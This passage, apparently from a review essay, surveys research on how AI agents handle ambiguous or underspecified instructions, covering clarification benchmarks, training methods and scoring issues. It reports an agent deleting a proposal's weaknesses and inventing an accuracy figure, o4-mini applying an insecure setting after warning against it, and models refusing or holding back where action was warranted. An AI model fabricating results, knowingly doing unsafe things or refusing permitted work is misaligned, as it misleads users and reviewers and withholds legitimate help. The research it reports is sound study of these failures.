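A stated assumption gives the user something to correct, but in three of the four conditions, answers that stated assumptions had lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the larger gaps, which are harder to fill correctly. If so, the assumptions didn't cause the loss, and we can't tell from this comparison whether stating them helped. The results do suggest that when a great deal is missing, stating an assumption is a poor substitute for asking a question.

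### Who decides which reading is correct

These tests can count a reading as wrong only because someone has decided which reading is right. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on that decision. They investigated why an agent that completes a task once may fail when it tries again. One agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%.

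To find out whether ambiguity was partly responsible, they rewrote the instructions to make the criteria for success explicit. They also let agents retry a failed task up to five times, with or without feedback from a simulated user about what had gone wrong. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model succeeded in all three runs.

| Model | Original wording | Clarified wording | Retries without detailed feedback | Retries with detailed feedback |
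|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

Clearer wording helped GPT-5 and Claude about as much as five chances to retry did. Kimi gained less from clearer wording but benefited greatly from feedback while working.

However, the researchers took their clarifications from the program that scores the tasks. Suppose a task asks for a copy of a spreadsheet, and the program accepts only one file name, which the task doesn't specify. An agent that chooses another name has followed the instruction but still fails. Telling it the name in advance improves its score without improving its understanding of English. Some of the gain may come from revealing requirements that no reader could have worked out.

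In such a test, the scoring program takes the place of the speaker's intention. This is fair if the instruction and its context point to one reading, because a reasonable hearer could be expected to find it. Liu and colleagues checked their tasks by asking three people to rate 100 of the pairs, and each judged at least 94 to be well designed. But if people who know English and the situation would split evenly between two readings, an agent that picks the "wrong" one hasn't shown a lack of understanding, and we can fairly criticise it only for not asking.

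### The proposal with a false result

An instruction can also state a result without specifying how to achieve it. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, October 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 90 tasks in a simulated desktop. One task required an agent to ensure a proposal would be accepted. The agent deleted the section on the proposal's weaknesses and raised a reported accuracy from 37% to 95%.

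If the agent misread anything, it misunderstood what the person wanted rather than the words. An instruction to get a proposal accepted sets no explicit limit on how to do it, and a better result would presumably impress the reviewers. The assistant must choose between two meanings of "the old reports with the drafts", but English doesn't give this instruction one sense that allows invented results and another that forbids them. The limit comes from what people know about proposals, including that reviewers rely on the figures in them.

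Alternatively, the agent may have recognised that nobody would have meant this and done it anyway. In another run, a user asked o4-mini to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. The model pointed out that this was insecure, recommended a safer setting and then applied the insecure one. This shows that a model can recognise a problem and still go ahead, but it doesn't show that the agent did so with the proposal, because the user in this run had named the unsafe setting, whereas the instruction about the proposal didn't mention changing any results.

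A third possibility is that the agent never considered what the user would think. Shayegani and colleagues added a general instruction to pause before each step and reflect on the situation. On the 30 tasks with ambiguous or missing information, the share in which Claude Opus 4 set out to do something undesirable fell from 56.7% to 20.0%. For GPT-5 it fell only from 86.6% to 73.3%. The instruction contained no information about what the user wanted in any particular task. Where it helped, the model could probably have inferred this already but hadn't tried to.

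The agent removed the proposal's section on weaknesses and gave a false accuracy figure. Some applicants might want to remove that section, so the agent could reasonably have asked about it. But the false figure would have been wrong even if the user had wanted it, for the same reason that a model shouldn't invent a death in the family to get a refund. Calling it a misreading would suggest that the instructions should have been clearer, but an agent shouldn't need to be told not to invent results.

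The high rates in this test don't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because the researchers discarded tasks that didn't reliably provoke the behaviour.

### Which questions agents ask

An agent that asks for clarification may still ask the wrong question. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven coding agents, including GPT5-Coder, Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder. The researchers altered 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing technical requirements, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. They then scored how much of the missing information the agents' questions covered.

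In a single reply, GPT5-Coder's questions covered 87% of the key points about what the user wanted but only 66% of the missing technical requirements, both the highest scores of any agent. In a longer conversation with a simulated user, it recovered 95% of the requirements. The agents differed more in how quickly they established requirements. GPT5-Coder established a requirement after 1.49 turns of conversation on average, and Qwen2.5-Coder after 2.40. Agents' single-reply scores were only weakly related to their conversation scores.

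Every problem in ClarEval has something missing, so an agent loses nothing by always asking for clarification. ClarEval's scores therefore measure how good an agent's questions are, but not whether it can tell when to ask them.

### Training models to ask

Rewarding a model for every question that tells it something new about the user would encourage useless questions. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would tell the agent something about her but wouldn't help it choose, whereas asking when she has to arrive would.

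CLEAT measures the value of a question by comparing how the agent does when it asks the question with how it does when it carries on as it otherwise would from the same point in the conversation. Suppose the agent books the right flight in five attempts out of ten if it carries on, in nine if it first asks about the arrival time, and in five if it first asks about the airline. The question about the arrival time is then worth 0.4, and the one about the airline is worth nothing. CLEAT has to repeat the comparison during training, because a question becomes more valuable as the agent gets better at using the answer and less valuable as it gets better at succeeding without it.

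Qwen3-4B, a small model trained in this way, had the highest average score in all ten settings the researchers tried. It beat the best alternative by 13.2 points on a travel-planning test and by 6.5 points on a test of whether a request lacks information. The training also improved the model itself, which still did better than it had before training when the researchers removed the separate component that decides what to ask.

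Pranav M R and colleagues report a larger improvement from training an assistant to recover hidden details of a picture. When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 78.2% of the details after training, up from 27.7%. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so the training had made it better at asking questions, not at guessing.

The improvement had drawbacks. With simulated users, the trained assistant's questions were at least 22 words longer on average, and the answers were also longer. When it could decide when to stop, it tended to stop too soon and recovered fewer details. Training it with simulated users who might lose patience didn't make it better at dealing with impatient ones. But the people who later used the assistant spent less time on the task overall, so the longer questions may have been worth reading.

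Needless questions and refusals also cause problems, which these averages can hide. Of the 17 models in AgentAbstain, only Claude Opus 4.7 did better on tasks where it should hold back (79.0%) than on tasks where it should act (76.5%). Gemini 3 Flash acted correctly in 91.7% of the tasks that required action but held back correctly in only 43.6% of the others. A manager whose instructions are usually clear and whose files are backed up might prefer Gemini 3 Flash, while one who often leaves things out and has no backups should prefer Opus.

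### Users who haven't made up their minds

The simulated users in these experiments know what they want from the beginning. In ClarEval, a script supplies prepared answers. CLEAT keeps the user's goal the same in both continuations, because otherwise a better result could be due to a change in the goal rather than to the question. Both methods therefore leave out users like the manager with the checklist, who don't know at the start exactly what they want.

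The logs of the three junior researchers suggest that users may commonly ask a question before they have decided exactly what they want. Wen and colleagues treat whatever a researcher added to her final question as something she had omitted from the first. She may sometimes have had it in mind all along. But she added it after reading an answer, which may have led her to decide that she cared only about one country or one decade. If so, a test that scores the first answer against her final question would mark the agent down for missing an intention she hadn't yet formed.

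Researchers could test whether an agent's questions change what people want by asking people to write down what they want before they see any questions or answers, and again afterwards. If the questions often changed what people wrote, the agent would have partly formed the intentions it seemed to recover.

### Shorthand between a user and a model

People who often talk about the same thing tend to find shorter ways of referring to it. After several requests to delete the old reports that have drafts, the manager might just write "the usual lot". Her assistant would understand, but a new colleague wouldn't. In Davidson's terms, the passing theory that worked for one message has become part of the assistant's prior theory for the next.

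None of these tests measures whether a language model and its user develop shorthand of this kind. The agents in AM-Bench start every run in a separate environment, with no history of working with the same person. ClarEval includes conversations, but it measures the number of turns and the information recovered, not whether the two sides come to use shorter expressions. The groups of language models that settled on a letter or an invented word formed conventions through repeated contact, but with each other rather than with people.

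A suitable test would give one person and one model a long series of similar tasks. If their messages became shorter without causing more mistakes, the researchers could show the later messages to a new model. If the new model did equally well, the messages were merely concise, but if it failed where the original model succeeded, the pair would have formed their own convention. The original model would need some record of the earlier tasks. Without one, it would be in the same position as the new colleague who reads "the usual lot".
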